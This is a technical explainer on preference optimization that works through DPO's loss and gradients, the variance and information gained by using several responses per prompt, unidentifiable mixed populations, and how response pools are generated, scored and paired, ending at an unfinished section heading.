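# Learning from several candidate responses per prompt in preference optimization

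## What preference learning does with one pair of responses

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model acting as a judge, picks the better of two answers to the same query, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked. Developers usually apply it after pre-training on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Part of its appeal is that people often find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good summary themselves.

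Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is one of the most widely used preference-learning methods. It learns from one pair of answers per query. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), developers still use DPO because it takes less compute than methods that keep sampling from the model during training, works in domains where no program can check an answer, and gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point than supervised fine-tuning alone.

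The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible complete response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word pieces that the model produces one at a time. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. It provides a baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved. A reward is a number for the quality of a response. It can come from a person, from a rule such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, or from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses a judge would prefer.

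### From a judgment to a loss

A judgment that one response is better than another contains no number, and training needs one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

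Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for noisy comparisons, in which the better response loses. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this property.

With enough judgments, one can estimate the scores that make those judgments most probable. A reward model does this with a neural network. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where "chosen" and "rejected" are the standard terms for the winner and loser of a comparison. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them in the wrong order.

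In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach that DPO simplified, the policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data. The procedure works, but it requires several large models at once and constant sampling from the policy.

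Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that some algebra makes the extra stage unnecessary. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so it is hopelessly expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

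r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, and so it cancels. What remains is a score that needs nothing beyond the two language models:

u(y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Rafailov and colleagues describe this quantity as an implicit reward. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, speak of an implicit preference score and write it u. "Implicit score" is the less confusing name, because many pipelines that use DPO also have an ordinary reward model, which scores responses before training begins. Putting u in the place of r in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

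L = −log σ(u_chosen − u_rejected)

An implicit score is positive when the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. The score measures this change in probability, not the probability itself. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the pairs in its training data.

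### What one gradient step does

Training changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the derivatives of the loss determine what the model learns. DPO has two of them per prompt, one for each response:

∂L/∂u_chosen = −σ(u_rejected − u_chosen)

∂L/∂u_rejected = +σ(u_rejected − u_chosen)

The derivative for each response is called its coefficient. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a negative coefficient pushes a response's probability up and a positive one pushes it down. In DPO, the two responses' coefficients are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

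The size of both coefficients is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, given the current implicit scores, assigns to the rejected response being preferred. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit scores are zero and the coefficients are −0.5 and +0.5. Once the chosen response's score is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the coefficients have shrunk to about 0.05 in size, and the pair has almost no further influence. If the rejected response has the higher score, their size grows towards 1 as the gap widens.

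In a single step, the training program passes both responses through the policy and the reference model, sums the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, and computes the two implicit scores and the difference between them. It then adjusts the policy to make the chosen response somewhat more probable and the rejected one somewhat less. The adjustment is larger the more the current scores favor the rejected response. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

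Many recent recipes divide each implicit score by the number of tokens in the response, so that long responses do not get large scores merely by being long. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives this version of the loss with β = 5. For a response of 500 tokens, that amounts to 0.01 per unit of total log-probability, which is smaller than the 0.1 that was common in 2023 without the division.

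### How a pool of responses becomes one pair

The DPO loss uses two responses per prompt. Developers can sample any number of responses before choosing the pair, and they often sample more than two.

The UltraFeedback dataset set the pattern. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and 17 models ranging in strength from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, they drew four models at random and had each write one response. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses in the same query, which makes the scores more consistent. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 comparison pairs in the result.

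DPO training on this dataset has mostly used far fewer comparisons. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) averaged the scores of each response, took the one with the highest mean as chosen, and drew the rejected response at random from the other three. The random draw was meant to give more variety and a harder comparison than always rejecting the lowest-scored response. Either way, two of the four responses go unused. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) counts about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs in the processed dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, so less than a fifth of the available comparisons are used in training. The resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, still scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama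 2.

For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses. They sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scored as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this best-versus-worst pairing conventional practice, though they found a better rule for picking the pair.

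Such experiments usually use AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Because the judge favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. When GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to be brief or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

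By this measure, training on one pair per prompt can improve a model substantially. Meng and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% before DPO and 40.3% after it. A gap that large is convincing, but smaller gaps deserve more caution now than they did in 2024. At that time, the corrected win rate ranked models almost exactly as human voters did on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.746 for 23 newer models.

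Single pairs remain the norm in recent open models. *Olmo 3* lists between 150,000 and 260,000 of them per model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of scoring behind each pair varies widely. With its pool of 30 models, the best-versus-worst rule requires a judge to score 30 responses per prompt, of which training uses two. The rule from UltraFeedback requires four scores. A more recent method requires no scoring. It takes one response from a large model as chosen and one from a small model of the same family as rejected. The preference data in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B in this way. However, Curci and colleagues show that any stylistic difference between two fixed models then predicts which response is chosen, whatever its quality.

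### Six responses to one prompt

Suppose a developer samples six responses, A to F, to one prompt and scores them with a reward model. The rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Training is already under way, so the implicit scores have moved away from zero. The developer keeps only the best response, A, and the worst, F, and applies DPO to that pair.

| Response | Reward | Implicit score u | DPO coefficient on the pair (A, F) |
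|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.310 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.310 |

The difference in implicit scores is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) = 0.690, the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371, and the coefficients are 0.690 − 1 = −0.310 for A and +0.310 for F. The step raises A's score and lowers F's. The coefficients are smaller in magnitude than the 0.5 of an untrained policy because A already scores higher than F.

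B, C, D and E contribute nothing to this calculation. Leaving out D is a problem because its reward is only 0.5, yet training has raised its implicit score to 0.4, twice that of A, the best response in the pool. With β = 0.1, as in Zephyr, the policy gives A about 7 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and D about 55 times. The reward model scores A above D, but the loss on A and F includes neither D's reward nor its implicit score. A step on A and F may still change D's probability, because all responses depend on the same parameters, but the change could go in either direction. More training on the same pair does not correct the problem either. As the gap between the implicit scores of A and F grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the prompt gradually stops influencing the policy, even if D's implicit score is still higher than A's.

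DPO also ignores the sizes of the rewards and uses only the fact that A scored higher than F, so the update would be identical if F had scored 0.8.

### Methods as lists of coefficients

The last column of the table summarizes what DPO does with this prompt, and other methods have the same kind of column. If a loss depends on the responses only through their implicit scores, the chain rule splits its gradient into one term per response. Each term is the response's coefficient times the gradient of its implicit score. The gradient of the implicit score doesn't depend on the loss, so these losses differ only in the coefficients they assign. Two formulas that look very different produce the same gradient if they assign the same coefficients.

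*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, used this idea to compare several training methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives every example response a coefficient of 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on sampled responses with a correct answer, gives those a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. DPO uses its logistic weight, with opposite signs for the two responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method introduced in the report, gives each response a coefficient based on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, plus a term that keeps the policy near the reference model.

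Papers use different conventions, so their numbers need care when compared. *DeepSeekMath* maximises an objective, whereas DPO as written above minimises a loss, so a positive coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* raises a response's probability. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) lists DPO's weight as plus or minus β times a logistic term. The extra β appears because that weight applies to the log-probability of a response, whereas Leng and colleagues, like the table, take the derivative with respect to u.

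DPO assigns the six responses the values −0.310, 0, 0, 0, 0 and +0.310. Choosing a different pair changes which two responses get the non-zero values. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as the one-against-one case of a loss over whole sets of responses, which can give all six responses non-zero values.

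## Why one pair per prompt wastes supervision, and when more responses help

The usual objection to training on one pair per prompt is that it wastes supervision. This objection combines claims about noise, information and identification, each of which needs its own evidence and suggests a different remedy. A gradient computed from two responses out of six is noisy because it depends on which two the pipeline picked. A single comparison also carries less information about the underlying scores than a ranking of all six. For some populations of users, two-way comparisons also leave the preferences unidentified, so even an unlimited number of them would fit several different accounts of what people want.

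### The noise from drawing one pair at random

Suppose the developer splits the six responses by reward into a chosen set (A, B and C) and a rejected set (D, E and F), which gives nine chosen–rejected pairs. Each time the prompt comes up, the training program draws one pair at random and applies DPO to it. Response D, whose implicit score had risen too far, appears in only three of the pairs, so its coefficient is zero two times out of three. Otherwise it is 0.550, 0.475 or 0.622, depending on whether D is paired with A, B or C. The average is 0.183 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the noise is larger than the signal. Averaging the DPO loss over all nine pairs gives D a coefficient of 0.183 every time.

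Leng and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Write g_pair for the gradient from one random pair and g_all for the average gradient over all pairs in the pool. Since every pair has the same chance of being drawn, the average over pairs is also the expected value of the random gradient once the pool is known:

g_all = E[g_pair | pool]

Averaged over prompts and pools, the two gradients therefore have the same mean, μ. The error of the random-pair gradient splits into two parts:

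g_pair − μ = (g_pair − g_all) + (g_all − μ)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term. For any given pool, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging over all pairs never increases the variance, and it lowers the variance whenever the pairs in a pool have different gradients. This is Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces an estimate with its conditional expectation. In their training runs, Leng and colleagues also saw lower and steadier gradient norms with all pairs than with random ones. This is expected, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, but it does not show that the trained model is better.

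The result compares the two methods per prompt, but averaging over six responses takes about three times as much computation as using one pair. With the same computation, the developer could train on one random pair from each of three prompts. Call the variance that remains after averaging V_pool, and the extra variance from drawing a single pair V_pair. Three prompts with one pair each have a variance of (V_pool + V_pair)/3, while one prompt with all its pairs has a variance of V_pool. Averaging therefore gives lower variance only if V_pair is more than twice V_pool, which the derivation doesn't guarantee. The argument for averaging is strongest when prompts are scarce. It is also stronger for offline datasets, where the developer typically draws the pair once and reuses it in every epoch, so further passes over the data don't average out the variance from that draw.

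This derivation doesn't apply to the best-versus-worst pair, because it needs every chosen–rejected pair to have the same chance of selection, and the best-versus-worst rule always picks A and F. Once the pool is known, there is no randomness left to remove. The expected gradient also differs, with a coefficient of 0 instead of 0.183 for D and 0.310 instead of 0.104 for F. The two methods minimise different losses, and which has the noisier gradient depends on the data. A case for using all the responses therefore has to rest on something other than variance, such as the fact that the best-versus-worst pair leaves D uncorrected. The advantage Leng and colleagues measured for groups does shrink against this baseline.

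The argument partly applies to Zephyr's random choice of the rejected response, because averaging over the three candidates would remove the noise from that choice. It does not apply to losses that add up the scores of a whole set inside a logarithm, as Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) does, because they are not averages over pairs and so have their own expected gradients.

### Picking a winner and ranking the responses

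Averaging reduces noise from judgments the pipeline already has, but whether a larger set of responses gives the developer more information depends on what the judge reports about the set.

The standard model for such judgments is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. The chance that a judge picks response i as the best of a set is

P(i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

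where the sum runs over the whole set. To produce a ranking, the judge picks the best response, removes it, picks the best of the remainder by the same rule, and so on.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, asked how many rounds of such feedback a learner needs to find a good item among n candidates. In each round the learner chooses k items and sees either the winner or the top m in order. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must end up with an item whose chance of beating the true best one is more than ½ − ε. If the learner sees only the winner, the number of rounds it needs is of the order

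(n / ε²) · ln(1/δ)

The lower bound does not depend on the set size k, so a learner told only which of fifty responses is best learns no faster, in order of magnitude, than one told which of two is better. If the learner sees the top m in order, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors.

Their explanation for the winner-only result is that competition cancels the benefit of testing more items at once. In a large set, any particular item rarely wins, so most rounds reveal little about it. A calculation with Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply an observation pins down unknown quantities, makes the size of the effect visible. Take k equally good responses and add up the information about each one's score. Seeing the winner yields 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.83 for six responses, and it can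 never exceed 1. A full ranking of six consists of five successive choices, from six, five, four, three and two responses, and yields

5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 3.55

which is about seven times as much as a pair. The judge must also read six responses instead of two. Per response read, the ranking yields 0.59, the pair 0.25 and the winner of six only 0.14. Asking people to pick their favourite from a long list is thus a poor use of their time if the aim is to learn the scores.

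Most preference pipelines have more information than the winner-only learner. A reward model that scores six responses orders all fifteen pairs, but best-versus-worst DPO uses only one of them. Splitting the responses into two sets of three uses nine. However, the theory assumes that each judgment is a fresh random draw from the Plackett–Luce model, so that errors cancel over many rounds. A reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so it repeats its mistakes. Its fifteen orderings are therefore strong evidence of how the reward model ranks responses, but weaker evidence of the preferences of the people it stands in for.

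Saha and Gopalan's setting also leaves out much of what makes training language models difficult. The list of items is fixed, there is no prompt, and nothing learned about one item carries over to another. The learner can also present the same item any number of times. A language model has to generalize from a few judged responses to prompts and responses that no judge has seen.

### Rankings when scores depend on features

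Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, allow that kind of transfer. They assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights. In a language model, the features could be the activations just before the last layer. Given n prompts with one comparison each, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). They measure this error only in directions in which the compared responses differ.

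There are two natural ways to estimate the weights from K ranked responses per prompt. One maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the entire ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, splits the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each as a separate Bradley–Terry comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that both converge. Their error bound for the full ranking grows with K², so the guarantee weakens as responses are added, but they think this is probably an artefact of a loose analysis. The bound for the split pairs has no K² factor, though it doesn't improve with K either.

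For large samples the order reverses, and the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance. The pairs within one ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, but the pairwise method counts that third pair as new evidence. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 samples, the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per ranking than with four.

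Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, supplied the improvement that these bounds lacked. They too assume linear rewards and Plackett–Luce rankings, but their learner, M-AUPO, chooses which responses to have ranked. In each round it picks the subset with the highest average uncertainty. After T rounds with K responses each, the shortfall of the learned policy from the best one is at most of the order

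d / √(K·T)

up to logarithmic factors, so larger subsets do improve the guarantee. Their lower bound, which no algorithm can beat, is of the order d / (K·√T). The two differ by a factor of √K, or about 2.4 for six responses. In terms of rounds, M-AUPO needs K times fewer to reach a given accuracy, and the lower bound leaves room for a saving of up to K² times.

That saving is in the number of rankings, and each ranking covers K responses. Using K times fewer rankings therefore leaves the total number of responses unchanged, apart from constant factors. If every response costs money to generate and judge, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a few large groups over many small ones. It is more relevant to a developer who has already paid for a pool of scored responses and is deciding how much of it to use.

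Real training departs from these assumptions. Zhu and colleagues point out that their proofs hold the features fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them, and that they study a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward. A DPO-trained policy moves by gradient steps, and its implicit scores are not linear in its parameters. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the learner has. The policy can choose a response that rarely appears in the data and whose reward is overestimated. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate fixes the problem, but ranking more responses of the kinds already in the data does not, because the problem comes from responses that are nearly absent from it.

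### Averaging does not remove a shared bias

Gupta and colleagues offer a different theoretical reason for using several responses. They prove that what they call alignment bias falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of chosen responses per prompt. The proof concerns some measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. The bias is the gap between the attribute's average under the trained model and its average over all acceptable responses. They assume that

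- the attribute has a finite variance, with one limit σ_max² that holds for every prompt;
- the k chosen responses are independent samples from the distribution of acceptable responses;
- the model can represent the true distribution, given enough data.

The average attribute of k independent samples differs from the true average by at most σ_max/√k in expectation. The proof then sets the trained model's average equal to this sample average, so the same bound applies to the trained model.

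The bound depends mostly on that last step. The calculation uses neither the MPO loss nor the rejected responses, so the bound would apply equally to a model that simply imitated the chosen ones. It is also much looser than its assumptions require, because the bias is an average over prompts, and independent errors on different prompts largely cancel. With M prompts and k chosen responses per prompt, the expected error is at most σ_max/√(k·M). For 60,000 prompts with one chosen response each, that is about 0.4% of σ_max, and using four chosen responses would lower it only to about 0.2%.

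The independence assumption fails in the pipeline that Gupta and colleagues use for on-policy training. They sample five responses per prompt from the model, score them with one reward model, and keep the top two as chosen and the bottom two as rejected. The five samples are drawn independently, but from the current policy rather than from the distribution of acceptable responses. The two chosen responses are no longer independent, because each had to outscore the other three on the same reward model. If the reward model favours long answers, both will tend to be too long.

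Adding more chosen responses does not reduce an error they all share. Suppose the reward model's bias toward length makes the chosen responses 80 tokens too long on average, and individual responses vary around this with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. For one prompt, the typical error in the average length of k responses is √(80² + 100²/k), which is 128 tokens for one response, 94 for four and 81 for a hundred. More responses reduce the random part but not the 80-token bias. Averaging over prompts doesn't reduce the bias either, because it is the same on every prompt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases in the reward source could distort the split into chosen and rejected sets, but the bound does not account for this.

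### Populations that pairs cannot tell apart

The results so far assume one set of scores to learn. But people differ, and a dataset of anonymous comparisons mixes their judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that two-way comparisons can then reveal nothing about their preferences.

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of the users like brevity and would score them 2, 0 and −2. The other half like detail and would score them −2, 0 and 2. When comparing short against medium, a user in the first group picks short with probability σ(2) = 88%, and a user in the second with probability 12%, so the average is 50%. Every other pair also averages 50%, because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to one. A population in which everybody is indifferent to length would produce the same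 data. DPO would learn from either population to leave the reference model's probabilities unchanged.

Asking each user for the best of all three separates the two populations:

| Population | Any two-way comparison | Short is best of three | Medium is best of three | Long is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer short, half prefer long | 50% each | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% each | 33% | 33% | 33% |

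The medium answer shows that the population is divided, because it wins half of its two-way contests but is almost nobody's favourite. A general theorem from econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models, shows that single choices from three or more options are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences. The conditions are strict. The theorem requires an unlimited number of users and rewards that are linear in known features. Those features must vary sufficiently across responses, extreme preferences must not be too common, and the responses shown to a user must not depend on that user's tastes.

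The benefit looks modest with finite data. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing a personality. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates which hidden group each user belongs to and trains a separate model for each group. When users chose between two phrases, the best models for the two opposed groups predicted their group's preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When users chose among three, both figures were 58.4%. Accuracy for the remaining group fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%. The experiment supports the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but a choice among three options also carries somewhat more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain may not come from identification.

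The impossibility applies when each person makes a single two-way comparison, so collecting more comparisons per person is an alternative to three-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues note that many varied pairs from the same user would also reveal that user's preferences, although the number required grows with the number of features. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that even repeating the same question helps. A 50–50 split on one pair can mean that each person answers at random, that the population is divided, or that people would rather have declared a tie, and anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. If annotators answer the same question twice, a lasting division shows up when different people disagree more often than one person gives conflicting answers. For short against medium in the example, two random users disagree 50% of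 the time, but the same user asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. Among indifferent users, both figures would be 50%. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's tastes, so annotators who remember their earlier answer will look more decided than they are. Detecting ties also requires giving annotators an option to abstain.

In the example, every answer has an average score of zero, so a developer who wants a single model that maximises average reward loses nothing by treating the population as indifferent. A developer who wants to serve the two groups separately loses a lot. In less symmetrical cases, even maximising average reward is a problem. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences, and DPO instead follows the Borda count, which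 ranks responses by how often they win against the others. Suppose that 60% of users prefer X to Y by 2 points and 40% prefer Y to X by 5. X wins 53% of comparisons, so DPO favours X, although Y's average score is 0.8 higher.

Sampling more responses for the same reward model to score does not address the problem, because the theorem is about three-way choices by individual people. A reward model trained on pooled two-way comparisons gives each response the same score for every user, and its ranking of six responses adds no information about how users differ beyond what was in those comparisons.

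## How to build a pool of responses and take one good pair from it

Any method that trains on a whole pool of responses has to beat DPO trained on one well-chosen pair. How hard that is depends on choices the developer makes before training: which models write the responses, how many they write and at what temperature, who scores them, and which two form the pair. Each choice takes computation or labour, and each can introduce an error that no loss function will remove.

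### Which models write the responses

Responses can come from other models or from the policy itself. Responses from other models, such as the 17 used to build UltraFeedback, take less work because a developer can reuse them for every new policy. They can also be better than what the policy would write. But training on a rejected response that the policy would almost never produce does little to correct the policy's mistakes. On-policy responses, which the developer samples from the model being trained, contain those mistakes. However, the developer has to generate and score them again for every model, and none of them can be better than the best response the policy can write.

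In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback prompts and made 10% or 20% of the data on-policy by sampling rejected responses from the model itself. With good chosen responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% at a 10% share and 39.2% at 20%. With poor chosen responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. A 10% share therefore helped about as much as 20%, but neither made up for poor chosen responses.

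They also prove that DPO does not directly change the probability of a response that appears in none of the pairs, which is a reason to include excellent responses in the pool, whatever their source.

### How many responses, and how varied

The best response in a pool tends to improve as the pool grows, but the gains shrink quickly. If the rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of two responses scores 0.56σ above the mean on average, the best of five 1.16σ, the best of twenty 1.87σ and the best of two hundred 2.75σ. For 60,000 prompts, going from five responses per prompt to two hundred means generating and scoring 12 million responses instead of 300,000.

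The first few responses help most in training too. When Xiao and colleagues applied DPO to the best and worst of two responses, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.75% to 31.86%. With the best and worst of five, it reached 45.23%. Going from two to five responses added 9 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 1 for a base version of Mistral.

A fixed pool size also wastes samples on prompts for which every response is about equally good. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the size by prompt. It starts with three responses, estimates the mean and spread of their rewards, and updates the estimate after each further response. It stops when the expected improvement in the best reward is too small to justify another sample. With a limit of 32, it drew an average of 7.8 responses per AlpacaEval 2 prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, and the selected responses won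 33.5% of comparisons, against 36.0% for the best of 32. The method must score each response before deciding whether to generate another, so it loses some of the speed of generating many at once. Its stopping rule also considers only improvement in the best response, whereas a preference pair needs a suitable rejected response too.

Temperature controls how varied the responses are. The sampling program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and yields near-copies. Raising it produces more variety but also more bad responses, which usually lowers the mean reward μ and raises the standard deviation σ. Under the normal approximation, the best of five responses still improves if μ falls by less than 1.16 times the increase in σ. For the best of two hundred, the limit is 2.75 times the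 increase, so you can use a higher temperature with a large pool. Xiao and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.8 throughout, and their findings on pool size may differ at other temperatures.

### Who scores the responses

Human ranking came first. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A labeler who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and settles 36 pairs. Settling the same pairs one at a time would mean reading 72 texts. The saving in reading comes with harder work per response, since sorting nine items can take 19 two-way comparisons and sorting four takes at most five. People also disagree. OpenAI's labelers gave the same answer as one another in about 73% of comparisons, so many of the 36 pairs would come out differently with another labeler. (OpenAI kept all pairs from a prompt in one training batch, because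 its reward model otherwise overfitted.)

A developer with a limited budget for human judgments can generate a large pool of responses and have people compare only some of the pairs in it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes this instead of the usual practice of generating a few responses and labeling either one pair or all of them. Choosing the most informative pairs is difficult, however. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection strategies in online DPO, where the current policy generates the responses during training, and random choice was a strong competitor.

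Reward models made pools of hundreds of responses practical, because scoring a response takes one pass through a network and no human time. However, their errors are systematic. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored the pairs in open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback, the model's scores matched the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. A mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the recorded choice is wrong, and some pairs contain nearly identical responses, but developers can expect a sizeable minority of pairs to be debatable.

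A general language model can also act as the judge. The developer can give it written instructions on what to reward and what to ignore, but reading every response with a large model takes more compute than running a small reward model. The large model also isn't always more accurate. Pan and colleagues found 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts on which a judge and their reward model ranked the responses differently, and DPO worked better on data they had selected with the reward model.

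The choice of scorer can matter more than the size of the pool. Meng and colleagues kept five responses per prompt but replaced their small ranking model with a stronger reward model, and the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO rose from 40.3% to 48.2%.

When answers are either right or wrong, a rule can replace the scorer. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge an action in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after it. It samples five responses per input at temperature 0.8. A response can serve as chosen if its verdict matches the audited label, and as rejected if it gives the opposite verdict. The 880 training inputs yielded 559 pairs, with at most two rejected responses per input. The rule takes almost no compute, but it checks only the verdict, and a response can reach the right verdict with a wrong explanation. It also yields no pair when all five responses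 are right or all are wrong. If the model is right half the time, 94% of prompts produce both right and wrong responses among the five. If it is right 90% of the time, only 41% do, so the rule discards most of the easy prompts.

### Why the best score in a large pool is too high

A score reflects both the response's quality and the scorer's error, so picking the highest score selects for both. The larger the pool, the more the scorer tends to have overrated the winner. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

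Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Write ρ for the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality. Then

expected quality = μ + ρ · (score − μ)

With ρ = 0.6, the best of five responses scores 1.16σ above the mean, but its expected quality is only 0.70σ above it, so the score is too high by 0.47σ. The best of two hundred scores 2.75σ above the mean, but its expected quality is only 1.65σ above it, so the score is too high by 1.10σ. In the worked example, response A has a reward of 0.9 but an expected quality of 0.76. Response F, at the bottom of the pool, has a reward of 0.2 but an expected quality of 0.34, so its reward is too low.

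In this simple model, quality still rises with pool size, but more slowly than the score. With a real scorer, a larger pool can lead to a worse top-scoring response. If a reward model greatly overrates one rare kind of response, such as a confident answer to an unanswerable question, a pool of five will seldom contain it but a pool of two hundred often will. Xiao and colleagues found that, across 1,000 prompts, the average reward of the three highest-scoring responses kept rising with pool size. The highest scores must rise as the pool grows, whether or not the responses improve, so this result isn't evidence of better responses.

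### How the best-versus-worst pair fails in large pools

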